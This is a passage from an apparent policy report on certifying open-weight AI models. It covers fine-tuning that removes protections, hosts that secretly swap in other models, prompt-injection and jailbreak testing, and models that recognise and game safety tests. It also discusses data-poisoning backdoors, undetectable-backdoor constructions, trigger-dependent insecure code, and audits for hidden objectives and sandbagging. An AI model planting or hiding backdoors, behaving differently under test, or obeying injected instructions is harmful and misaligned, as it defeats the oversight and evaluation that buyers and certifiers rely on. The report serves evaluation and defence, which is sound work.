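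Fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior on subjects unrelated to the training. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave malicious or otherwise alarming answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. Few companies would deliberately choose such training data, but the result suggests that retesting a derivative only on the topic it was trained for isn't enough.

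*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites experiments in which researchers removed a model's protections for less than a dollar, and a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that this can take only minutes. The paper notes that it also works on closed models that customers can fine-tune. European rules may not cover it, because they put new obligations on someone who modifies a model only if the modification is significant, and removing protections takes too little computing power to count. A certifier that used the same threshold to decide which modified copies need a new certificate would miss the most dangerous ones.

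Developers have tried to make protections harder to remove. Tamirisa and colleagues reported in 2024 that their tamper-resistant training withstood thousands of steps of further training, but other researchers soon defeated it with modest changes to the attack. Filtering the training data has worked better, since a model can't easily be made to reveal what it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters without texts on dangerous biology. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such texts, over ten times more than earlier methods withstood. But they could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. Filtering would also be hard to apply to cyberattacks, because attacking software requires much of the same knowledge as writing and repairing it.

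A ministry can therefore use a certificate for refusals to judge how its own unmodified chatbot will respond to the public. But a security agency that wants to know what a determined criminal will get out of the same weights would need the certifier to measure what the model can do without its protections.

### Checking a hosted service

A buyer who rents access to a model doesn't receive the file, so they can't hash it. The host can save money by running a more compressed copy or by sending some requests to a cheaper model. The host also controls the model name returned with each answer.

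The buyer can compare the host's answers with those of a trusted copy. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin do this with a statistical test of whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model. About a third of the Llama services they audited deviated from the reference weights, according to *One Token Is Enough* (2026). A deviation does not prove fraud, because honest hosts also use different settings and software.

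*API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to separate honest differences from cheating. The auditor sends 200 varied requests and runs each answer through its own copy of the advertised model, which gives the probability of every token in the answer. An improbable token is surprising, and the surprise s is the negative logarithm of its probability. The auditor subtracts H, the surprise the model would expect on average at that point, adds up the differences over the whole answer and divides by their expected spread, √V:

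z = Σ(s − H) / √V

If the advertised model wrote the answer, z should usually be close to zero. A host's settings tend to shift the scores of all the answers together, so the auditor first adjusts the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks words, until the scores center on zero. Answers from another model still stand out after this adjustment. The auditor counts the answers with z above 3 and compares that count with what the advertised model produces under 16 to 19 honest configurations.

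On 26 apparently honest services, the test raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. The researchers also simulated hosts that sent 10% of requests to another model. The test caught them at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings, and each audit cost under 16 cents in fees. Two older tests, adapted to the same conditions, caught none of the substitutions they were tried on. But *API-TAIL* failed when the substitute was the previous version of the same Qwen model, running on its developer's platform with default settings. It never caught 10% substitution and caught 25% substitution only 7% of the time. A dishonest host could well choose the previous version, since customers would be unlikely to notice.

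The test also accepts some differences in numerical precision, so a service could pass while running a compressed copy that the certificate doesn't cover. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that text alone can reveal when a 4-bit copy has replaced a 16-bit one, but that detection depends on the model and the questions. A certifier would have to decide which precisions its certificate covers before it could say whether a host had broken the rules.

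*Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared six outside hosts of a DeepSeek model with DeepSeek's own service. All six differed measurably from the official service, while a repeat test of that service did not. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was compression, different software or another version of the model. The differences had little detectable relation to scores on a science quiz. On one host, the success rate on computer tasks fell from 82.6% for tasks that used the model least to 13.6% for tasks that used it most, though longer tasks may simply be harder. The researchers work at Tencent, a Chinese technology company whose cloud services compete with several of these hosts, so a buyer might prefer to get such results from somebody else.

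Moonshot's Kimi Vendor Verifier checks whether hosts' copies of its models work. According to Wu and colleagues, it sends about 4,000 requests and checks, among other things, whether the model calls outside tools correctly and can finish long programming tasks. These checks are closer to what a customer cares about than a comparison of word probabilities. *Token Arena* (2026) continuously scores services on how closely they match the developer's own. It doesn't penalize hosts for compression they disclose, which seems a sensible rule for a certifier too.

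A host can defeat any of these checks if it recognizes the test questions. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warned that such a host can send them to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one. Keeping the questions secret only helps until the host has seen them. Questions that look like ordinary traffic are harder to spot, and repeated checks at irregular times make cheating riskier. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial resellers, cautions that passing a statistical test does not certify that a service is faithful.

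Some researchers would rather verify a hosted service through its hardware. A chip could sign a statement of exactly which weights and software it had loaded, and the buyer could compare that statement with the certificate. This would identify the model far more directly than any sample of text. But the buyer would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which for most advanced AI chips is an American or Chinese company.

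### What a ministry would still know

Suppose a finance ministry buys a chatbot for taxpayers. The supplier started with a certified model, fine-tuned it on tax law, compressed it to 4 bits, added a system prompt and a search tool, and runs it on rented servers. As in the earlier example, the original model produced 12 working exploits in 100 cases, which is within this ministry's limit of 20. The chatbot might produce 5 or 60, and the certificate doesn't rule out either figure.

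| What the supplier did | What the certificate still tells the ministry | What the ministry could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Started from the certified model | How the original behaved in the tests | Records showing that the hash of the starting file matched |
| Fine-tuned it | Little about refusals or accuracy | The certifier's tests, run again on the new file |
| Compressed it | Little without another test, though moderate compression often does little harm | The recipe, so that an auditor can rebuild the file, and tests of the compressed copy |
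| Added a prompt and a search tool | Nothing, unless the tests used the same ones | Tests of the finished service |
| Ran it on rented servers | Nothing about what is running there | Regular comparison with a trusted copy |

For the last check, the supplier would have to deposit its final weights with the ministry or an auditor, who could then hash them, test them and use them as the trusted copy. The original certified model couldn't serve as that copy, because the chatbot would differ from it even if the supplier was honest. A supplier that refuses may have commercial reasons, but the ministry would then be relying mostly on the supplier's word.

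The certificate is still useful for choosing a starting model, and the ministry can use its published tests instead of inventing its own. The ministry also has reason to follow the certifier's later findings. If the certifier finds a serious flaw in the original model, the chatbot may well have inherited it, and the ministry should check at once. A good result for the original is much weaker evidence about the chatbot, because any of the supplier's changes could have undone it.

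A certifier could offer cheaper certificates for derivatives, each with its own hash and a shorter set of tests. It could not keep up with every derivative on Hugging Face, so it would have to start with those that governments and hospitals buy. It would also need a rule for which updates require new tests, a problem that WHO already faces with new versions of tuberculosis software.

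## Testing behavior: what a sample of answers can prove

A ministry can use the hash on a certificate to check which test results apply to its copy of a model. How useful those results are depends on the questions testers asked. Testers can't ask every possible question, because a model accepts any text, so they infer from a sample of answers how it will behave the rest of the time, much as pollsters do with voters.

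### From a set of uses to a failure rate

Suppose several ministries want a model to read staff email, and need to know how often instructions hidden in a message will hijack it. The certifier first decides which email its result should cover, such as a year of incoming messages at ministries that work in Portuguese. It then draws a sample of those messages, ideally at random. Real government email is confidential, so testers usually have to invent messages that resemble it.

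CAISI, the American testing office, tested an open Chinese model in July 2026. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a simulated office in which testers planted instructions in made-up emails, calendar entries and documents, then recorded whether the model carried them out. They had collected 31 attacks from public sources. They chose the most effective attack for each situation on one set of scenarios and measured it on another, because an attack that succeeded by chance on the first set would otherwise have looked stronger than it was.

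The certifier should run each prompt several times, because a model may give a safe answer nine times and a dangerous one the tenth. Settings also affect the results. On mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower without a prompt recommended by its developer, Z.ai. CAISI used Z.ai's settings and tested a copy compressed to 8 bits, the version Z.ai seemed to serve to its customers. CAISI also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its setup.

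Somebody then has to decide which answers count as failures. Testers can fairly easily see whether a model forwarded a password to a stranger, but judging whether an answer about a pathogen would help a poisoner is much harder. With thousands of answers to judge, they often have another AI model do it.

Finally, the certifier states how uncertain the result is. If the 100 cases in the earlier example are a random sample, the model that produced working exploits in 12 of them could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from 7% to 20%, which only just meets the limit of a country that accepts 20%. The stricter country, which accepts 5%, could pass a bad model by chance, because a model with a true rate of 8% would produce five exploits or fewer in about 18% of such tests. A careful certifier would therefore compare the top of the range with the pass mark and ask the model more questions if the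 result is close.

### The rule of three

A test with no failures at all is easy to overrate. Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of uses, and the certifier runs n independent trials. Each trial goes well with probability 1 − p, so all of them go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The certifier wants the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so

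p ≈ 3/n

If a certifier finds no failures in a random sample of n answers, it can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 3/n, because a higher rate would produce at least one failure in more than 95% of such samples. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Nuclear inspectors use a related calculation to decide how many containers to open.

Three thousand clean trials, meaning trials without a failure, put the failure rate below about 1 in 1,000. A service that handles a million requests a day could still fail about 1,000 times a day. To lower that limit to ten failures a day, the certifier would need 300,000 clean trials.

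At the price of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, 300,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each cost about $1,000. Finding 300,000 sufficiently different questions is the hard part. If the certifier writes 300 questions and asks each one ten times, it gets 3,000 answers, but a model that answers a question safely once will usually do so again. In the worst case, those answers count as only 300 trials, and the limit the test can put on the failure rate is 1 in 100.

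Just running a long task takes a lot of computation. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), in which K3 could use up to 100 million tokens for each attempt to break into a simulated company network. K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%. But one success is enough to prove that K3 can complete the attack, at least on a network without active defenders.

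In the same assessment, K3 tried to exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious result, while the most capable models did so on about 20 of the 41. This is good evidence that K3 was weaker than those models. It is only weak evidence that K3 can't do it, because by the rule of three, zero successes in 41 attempts is consistent with a success rate of up to about 7%. That limit applies only to flaws like the ones tested, and hospital software may be easier to attack than a browser that Google's engineers have spent years hardening.

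### Where the inference breaks

More trials don't help if the prompts come from the wrong population. In late 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on subjects on which the Chinese Communist Party has an official line. Its answers matched about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and fewer in Spanish and Arabic. A test with equal numbers of Chinese and English questions would give about 17%, and one with nine English questions for every Chinese one would give 9%. The certifier should report each language separately and let buyers weight the results by their own mix of languages.

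The wording of a request can matter as much as the language it is written in. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks that CAISI sent it, but it refused none of ten tasks that asked it to build exploits without giving a reason. A certificate stating that the model "refuses malicious cyber requests" would have been accurate but misled almost everyone who read it.

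Testers can vary the circumstances in which they question a model. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) describes how Vals AI, a private American testing company, put hundreds of political questions to models in several languages, with different descriptions of the user, and with and without agent software. Some Chinese models criticized the Chinese government freely. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash began its answer with "Yes". But an answer could count as pro-China if it was favorable to China "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". Ozerov is open about this choice, and a buyer in Hanoi or Riyadh might choose a different standard.

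Sampling also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. This assumption has become less certain now that Chinese models increasingly recognize tests, as Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*.

Hostile users are a different problem because they search for prompts that make the model fail. If each new wording had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of getting past a model's protections, someone who tried 1,000 wordings would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. With an open model, they can do this on their own machine, where nobody will notice. None of the public attacks in CAISI's test hijacked GLM-5.2. The testers then used a program that kept adjusting an attack to suit the model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of this than other open models and fewer than American closed ones. For attacks, a certificate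 should record how hard the testers tried, because a failure rate over ordinary traffic is a poor guide to how well the model would resist a determined attacker.

Automated graders make mistakes in both directions. If a grader misses half of all failures, 3,000 trials with no reported failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2 in 1,000, rather than 1 in 1,000. If it wrongly flags 1% of good answers, it will report about 30 failures in 3,000 trials of a model that had none. Results also depend on what the grader is told to check. Jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so a grader that checked only whether the model had complied would have overstated the danger. CAISI measured both compliance and detail, but its biology test did not measure accuracy, so a long, confidently wrong answer would have scored as dangerous as a correct one.

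The certifier can check the grader effectively by having people grade a random sample of the answers, including ones the grader passed, and publishing how often they disagree with it. The certifier should also use an open-weight grader and print its hash in the certificate, because the owner of a closed grader could change or withdraw it, and then nobody could repeat the scoring.

The last problem is contamination, meaning the test questions were in the model's training data. Suppose a model can solve half of all problems of some type, but has memorized 30% of the test answers. It will score 65%. Contamination may do more harm in a test of refusals, because a developer who knows the dangerous requests on the test can train the model to refuse those and little else.

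DeepSeek's V4 Pro shows how hard contamination is to prove. According to CAISI (2026), the model looked about as capable as two-month-old American models on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but closer to the eight-month-old GPT-5 on CAISI's tests. On a public test of repairing software, V4 Pro scored 74% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI keeps secret, they scored 44% and 60%. Memorized questions would explain the wider gap, but so would a harder test or one that needs different skills. V4 Pro also did much worse than Opus on CAISI's hacking challenges, even though those are public. To separate these explanations, testers would need new questions of the same type and difficulty as the old ones.

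### The American tests of Chinese models

The United States has published more government tests of Chinese open models than the developers' customers could easily have run themselves. These are the main ones:

| Published | Model tested | Compared with | Some of the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Behind on almost every test; much easier to hijack and jailbreak |
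| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss, DeepSeek models | Best Chinese model at its release; highly censored in Chinese |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind; often cheaper than a comparable American model |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Probably the best open model at its release; mixed results on protections |
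| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with Britain) | Leading American models, GLM-5.2 | Well behind the leaders at hacking, ahead of GLM-5.2 |

The American government had an interest in the results. NIST, the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, published the first of them in a press release, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In it, Secretary Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". In a November report, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) likewise compared Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment and made "Build the American Alternative" its first recommendation.

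The 2025 evaluation ran 19 benchmarks. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely to follow hijackers' instructions. Differences this large are unlikely to come from small samples or slightly unfair settings. The propaganda finding is easier to misread. NIST reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as the American ones. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives the underlying rates as 5% of answers in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2 to 3% for the American models.

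Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* called CAISI's evaluation a "political hit piece". Hartford makes models that don't refuse requests, and so has an interest too. The article wrongly says that CAISI left out other open models. CAISI included gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, though no other American or European ones. Two other complaints are better: some of the benchmarks were secret, so outsiders could not check them, and CAISI looked for Chinese political bias but not American bias, when a buyer in Jakarta would presumably want to know about both.

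The choice of tests also affects the measured gap between American and Chinese models. CAISI's chart for V4 Pro shows the United States pulling further ahead, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out that the Artificial Analysis index shows a roughly steady gap. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, so it didn't pick them after seeing the scores. Readers still can't rule out that those tests happened to suit American models.

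A less obvious difficulty is that CAISI changed the setup of the American models between tests. When it compared their skills with those of GLM-5.2, it used versions without outside filters, which ordinary customers can't get. When it measured resistance to misuse, it turned the filters on for the American models and ran the Chinese ones without any. CAISI discloses all this, and each choice is defensible, since somebody who downloads GLM-5.2 gets no filter with it. But a ministry can install its own filter, so it would learn more from a test of GLM-5.2 with a filter than from a comparison with a finished American product.

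Some of CAISI's results favored Chinese models. In 2025 it found that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, but in 2026 it found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven tests. It also reported that Kimi K2 Thinking was relatively uncensored in languages other than Chinese, and that GLM-5.2 was probably harder to hijack than other open models. Findings against a tester's own interest are easier to believe, and these suggest that CAISI's staff report what they measure, so a foreign buyer could reasonably use the tables and ignore the press releases.

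### Rerunning the test

The buyer doesn't have to rely on that judgment by CAISI's staff, because anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.2 and rerun the tests. This is the main advantage open models offer a certifier. With a closed model, outsiders have to use whatever version the company offers that day and can never get the unfiltered versions that CAISI used.

Outside tests are often all there is. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reported on a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which looked at 857 releases by nine leading Chinese developers. It found published safety results for 31 of them, and only nine had results available by launch. The companies may have run other tests privately. But because the weights are open, independent researchers can stress-test the models themselves, as Özcan, Petropoulos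 and Reddel note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

For a second laboratory to rerun the full test, the certifier would have to publish the hash, the prompts, the settings, the software versions, the grader and the model's raw answers. Randomness and small differences between chips would keep the second laboratory from getting the same answers word for word, so it would compare failure rates instead. If the certifier found 12 exploits in 100 cases and the second laboratory found 18, chance alone would produce a difference that large about a quarter of the time, so neither would have reason to accuse the other. If the second laboratory found 40, somebody made a mistake or lied, and the raw answers would help to identify who was at fault.

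CAISI, an American government office, has already done a small version of this. It ran DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models on its own servers and confirmed some of the scores that the Chinese companies had published. A Chinese university and an American laboratory would each be glad to expose the other's errors, so if both get the same failure rate from the same file, a buyer who trusts neither has little reason to doubt it. Most certificates would never need a rerun, because knowing that a capable and unfriendly laboratory might try one would be enough to keep the certifier honest.

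A laboratory that repeats a test with the certifier's prompts and grader will also reproduce their faults, so some reruns should use fresh prompts and human graders. Reruns also require powerful hardware. CAISI rented some of Nvidia's best chips to run GLM-5.2, and few of the countries that most need a neutral certificate can afford to do the same. They would have to rely on other people's reruns, which is still better than relying on a single tester.

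The larger obstacle is that some tests are secret. Eight of the nine skill tests in the GLM-5.2 assessment are public, but the question sets for hijacking and malicious requests are private. Hartford's complaint about secret benchmarks therefore applies most strongly to the results a safety certifier would care about most.

### Public questions and secret ones

CAISI has good reason to keep its questions secret. If it published them, developers could train their next models on them, and a good score would then mean very little. A held-out (secret) test prevents this, but readers have to trust the tester about what the questions were, how hard they were and whether the model really failed them. With a public test, readers can check these things themselves, but developers can train on the questions.

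Test questions are easier to keep secret from some developers than from others. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers, so Z.ai and DeepSeek never saw the questions. It tested the American models over the internet, which meant sending the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Contracts may forbid the companies to keep the questions, but outsiders can't check that. A certifier that tested only downloaded models wouldn't have this problem.

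Open weights also make it practical to withhold the test questions until after the test. Because a released file never changes, the certifier can write new questions after the release and know that they weren't in the training data. It can run the test on its own servers and then publish everything. Developers can train future models on those questions, but this doesn't affect the result for the model already tested, and anyone can rerun that test as long as copies of the file exist.

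A certifier could write 1,000 questions and publish only the 500 that gave the answer it wanted. To rule this out, it could publish a hash of the full question set before the test. When it later releases the questions, anyone can calculate the hash and confirm that they are the same ones. Readers have to take CAISI's word for its advance commitment for V4 Pro, so a published hash would have made that commitment more convincing. The certifier would also need to number its hashes in a public log. Otherwise it could publish hashes of five question sets and reveal only the most convenient set.

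New questions for every model are expensive and make models harder to compare, because the October questions may be easier than the July ones. CAISI deals with a similar problem by using item response theory, a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them:

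chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

If some questions appear in both tests, or the certifier runs some models on both, it can estimate how much harder one test was and adjust the scores. The shared questions have to stay secret between tests, so the certifier could publish most of a test after a delay, but not all of it.

Some questions should never become public. A list of the biology requests that a model failed to refuse would help someone who wanted to poison people. The certifier could have laboratories in, say, Brazil, India and Switzerland each write a third of these questions, keep them secret from the other two and run them on the same model file. No single government could then leak or rig the whole test. If a developer got hold of one laboratory's questions, its model would probably do suspiciously well on that third.

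Splitting the test among three laboratories makes each laboratory's result less precise. If each runs 1,000 trials without a failure, their combined results put the failure rate below about 1 in 1,000, but each laboratory's results alone can only put it below about 3 in 1,000. A leak that slightly improved a model's results would be hard to distinguish from chance. The laboratories would also need to agree on what counts as a failure before they start.

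The certifier could also let critics inspect the test. NIST is starting a program that offers researchers a "sequestered testbed environment" for evaluation. In a similar facility run by the certifier, a developer's engineers or a rival country's scientists could read the questions under supervision and watch the test, but not take copies away. The developer's engineers could still describe the questions to colleagues, so the certifier should admit them only after the weights are public and retire the questions they have read.

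## Behavior that tests may miss: backdoors and models that recognize a test

All these tests, public or secret, measure how often a model fails on the kinds of input the testers thought to send. A backdoor is planted behavior that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd string of characters, a topic or a date. A ministry could use a model with a backdoor for a year without noticing anything, until somebody who knew the trigger put it in an email for the ministry's assistant to read. Models also sometimes behave differently when they recognize a test, so good behavior in a test is weaker evidence than it seems of how a model will behave in use.

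### How a backdoor gets into a model

A developer can deliberately train a backdoor into a model. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, did this to four copies of a small Qwen model to practice finding backdoors. Nine-tenths of the training examples were ordinary instructions. The rest taught the backdoor and included near misses, which taught the model when to behave normally. One finished model quoted the villain Voldemort to users who gushed about Harry Potter, but not to users who only mentioned the books.

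An outsider can also plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, since developers collect much of it from the public web. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of normal text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens. If the attack worked, the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

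The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make big models impractical to poison. If success depends on the number of documents instead, a few hundred web pages might be enough to poison a big model.

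Kimi K3.1 Pro is about 230 times as large as the largest model in this experiment, so the result may not hold at that size. The backdoor also produced only gibberish, which is fairly harmless. More importantly, Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. However, Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that backdoors could survive safety training, and that training a model against its bad behavior could teach it to hide the trigger. But they planted their backdoors at a later stage, so neither study shows whether a backdoor from a poisoned web page would survive the training that follows.

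Because of poisoning, an honest company in any country could release a model with somebody else's backdoor in it, so a certifier can't rely on the developer's honesty.

### The odds of hitting a trigger

Suppose the trigger is a particular sequence of three tokens, and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000. The number of possible sequences is

100,000³ = 10¹⁵

A prompt of 1,000 random tokens contains 998 runs of three. A test with 300,000 such prompts, the large test described earlier, therefore tries about 3 × 10⁸ sequences, and its chance of including the trigger is

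3 × 10⁸ / 10¹⁵ = 3 × 10⁻⁷

or about 1 in 3 million. Trying every sequence would take about a trillion prompts. With answers of 1,000 tokens, that would cost roughly $3.5 billion at the price of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, and a fourth token in the trigger would multiply the bill by 100,000.

By the rule of three, 300,000 clean trials put the model's failure rate in ordinary use below 1 in 100,000. This is true even if the model has a backdoor, because ordinary users almost never type the trigger. But an attacker who knows the trigger can make the model fail on the first attempt.

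Real test prompts consist of ordinary language, so they are even less likely to contain the trigger if the attacker has chosen words that nobody would normally put together. A test is more likely to find the backdoor if similar phrases also set it off. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger set off the tested backdoors. If a million different sequences worked, the test above would have about a 26% chance of hitting one. But a careful attacker can prevent similar phrases from working. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model to answer harmful requests after a trigger, it still refused when they used a similar trigger.

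### The undetectability theorem

Random questions seldom find a backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that for some models, inspecting the weights also fails to find one. They studied classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. In their example, a bank hires an outside company, "Snoogle", to train a model that approves or rejects loans.

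Snoogle delivers a backdoored classifier h̃ and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can take any application x and change it slightly into x′ so that the decision flips:

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h̃ from a classifier that an honest company would have trained. "Efficient" excludes methods that would take far too long, such as trying every possible key.

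The first of the two constructions uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. Snoogle builds the checking procedure into the classifier. A crooked applicant's form contains a valid signature in details nobody looks at, such as the last digits of the loan amount, and the classifier reverses its decision when it finds one. A tester without the key can't forge a signature, so no feasible number of questions will turn up an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Seeing other people's doctored forms doesn't help the tester make a new one. This works for any classifier if secure digital signatures exist, an assumption most online banking already relies on.

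But the first construction only defeats testers who query the model, and someone who read the weights might notice the signature check. The second construction defeats people who read the weights too. Some simple models begin with a large set of random numbers, which stay fixed while training fits a rule on top. Snoogle follows the training procedure and uses the right data, but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Detecting the pattern would require solving a problem at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers believe that no efficient algorithm can solve these, and some modern encryption relies on that belief. The bank could therefore have all the weights and training data and still be unable to detect the backdoor.

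Goldwasser and colleagues proved this second result for only two types of model: random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer of random units. For the networks, they needed a different assumption, that finding a planted pattern in noisy data is hard. A modern language model has dozens of layers, and training adjusts nearly all of its weights, so the proof doesn't cover it. The paper's statement that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is broader than its theorem about testers who have the weights.

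If the theorem's assumptions hold, no efficient method can find every backdoor in every model, so a company that sells a universal detector is promising too much. The theorem does not show that searching Kimi's weights is hopeless. The signature construction is probably a greater worry for closed and hosted models, because a large network could in principle check signatures and outsiders can only query those models. Such a backdoor would also survive some further training, so a buyer couldn't count on fine-tuning to remove it.

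The theorem applies to an expert who controls the training. Goldwasser and colleagues expect backdoors made by poisoning data to leave statistical traces. An outsider who plants 250 poisoned web pages should therefore be easier to catch than a developer, or an intelligence service working with a developer.

### DeepSeek's code for Tibet and Falun Gong

A model can respond badly to a trigger that nobody planted. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test of DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model released in January 2025. CrowdStrike, an American security company, ran the downloaded weights so that the filters in DeepSeek's app couldn't affect the results. It wrote 50 programming tasks and added an irrelevant phrase about the customer to the model's standing instructions, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet". It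 tried 121 configurations of these phrases and sent each prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. Another AI model graded the code, with 91% accuracy on 85 answers that a person had also scored.

R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the instructions contained no added phrase. According to Lawfare, the rate for a Western open model in the same test was 16%. When the instructions said R1 was writing code for an industrial control system in Tibet, its rate rose to 27.2%. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, also led to significantly worse code. R1 refused to write anything for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after drafting a detailed plan in its reasoning.

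The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each configuration produced 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If the baseline also came from 250 answers, a gap that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time, or in three or four of the 121 configurations. The clustering of bad results on subjects the Chinese government censors is more convincing, because it is unlikely to have happened by chance.

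CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code, though sabotage would explain this pattern. It suggests the pattern is a side effect of other training. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and a model trained to do so may have learned to associate certain names with something bad, then behaved worse whenever they appeared. This would resemble the result of Betley and colleagues, whose model became malicious on unrelated subjects after training on insecure code. Some of the flawed code for the Tibetan bank also wasn't valid PHP, the language it was supposed to be in, which counts against sabotage because a saboteur would want the program to run.

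The results may have more mundane explanations. The grader may have scored code more harshly when it contained a sensitive name, or some political phrases may have interfered with the model's coding. A certifier could test the first explanation by removing the names before grading. It couldn't tell from the code alone whether anyone at DeepSeek intended the flaws, but a Tibetan bank would need to fix them either way.

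CrowdStrike found the effect because it could guess which subjects to try. A certifier can make similar guesses for every government with a stake in a model, and should also test American models with the names of US adversaries. This approach won't find a trigger that nobody would guess.

### Searching with the weights

Several groups have planted behavior in models and asked others to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues had four teams investigate a model secretly trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. The three teams that had the weights and training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not. In another exercise that year, Taylor and colleagues found that testers who could only question models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

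In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the exercise many times. They made 56 models with 14 hidden behaviors, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, then made ten guesses, and succeeded if one of them was right.

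With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied openings of documents for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58%. Tools that read the suspect model's internal activity did worse than the best tool, and on the models trained hardest not to confess, they did worse than conversation alone. That is surprising, because access to the weights is supposed to be the certifier's great advantage. These tools did poorly partly because the agent used them badly. For example, one tool showed activity related to the format of programming contests, which was a real clue, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles.

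Detection depended heavily on how the model had been trained, which a certifier wouldn't know. When the model had learned its behavior from documents that described it, the best tool found the behavior in over 80% of runs. When the model had learned from example conversations and had the toughest training against confession, the average success rate across tools was 22%.

The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and now outdated model, and a current model would probably do better. But real hidden behavior may be harder to find, because the researchers planted theirs with brief extra training, which tends to leave clear traces. The agent was also told that every model had hidden behavior, and it had to make ten guesses each time, so the results don't show how often it would report hidden behavior in a model that has none.

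### Scanners

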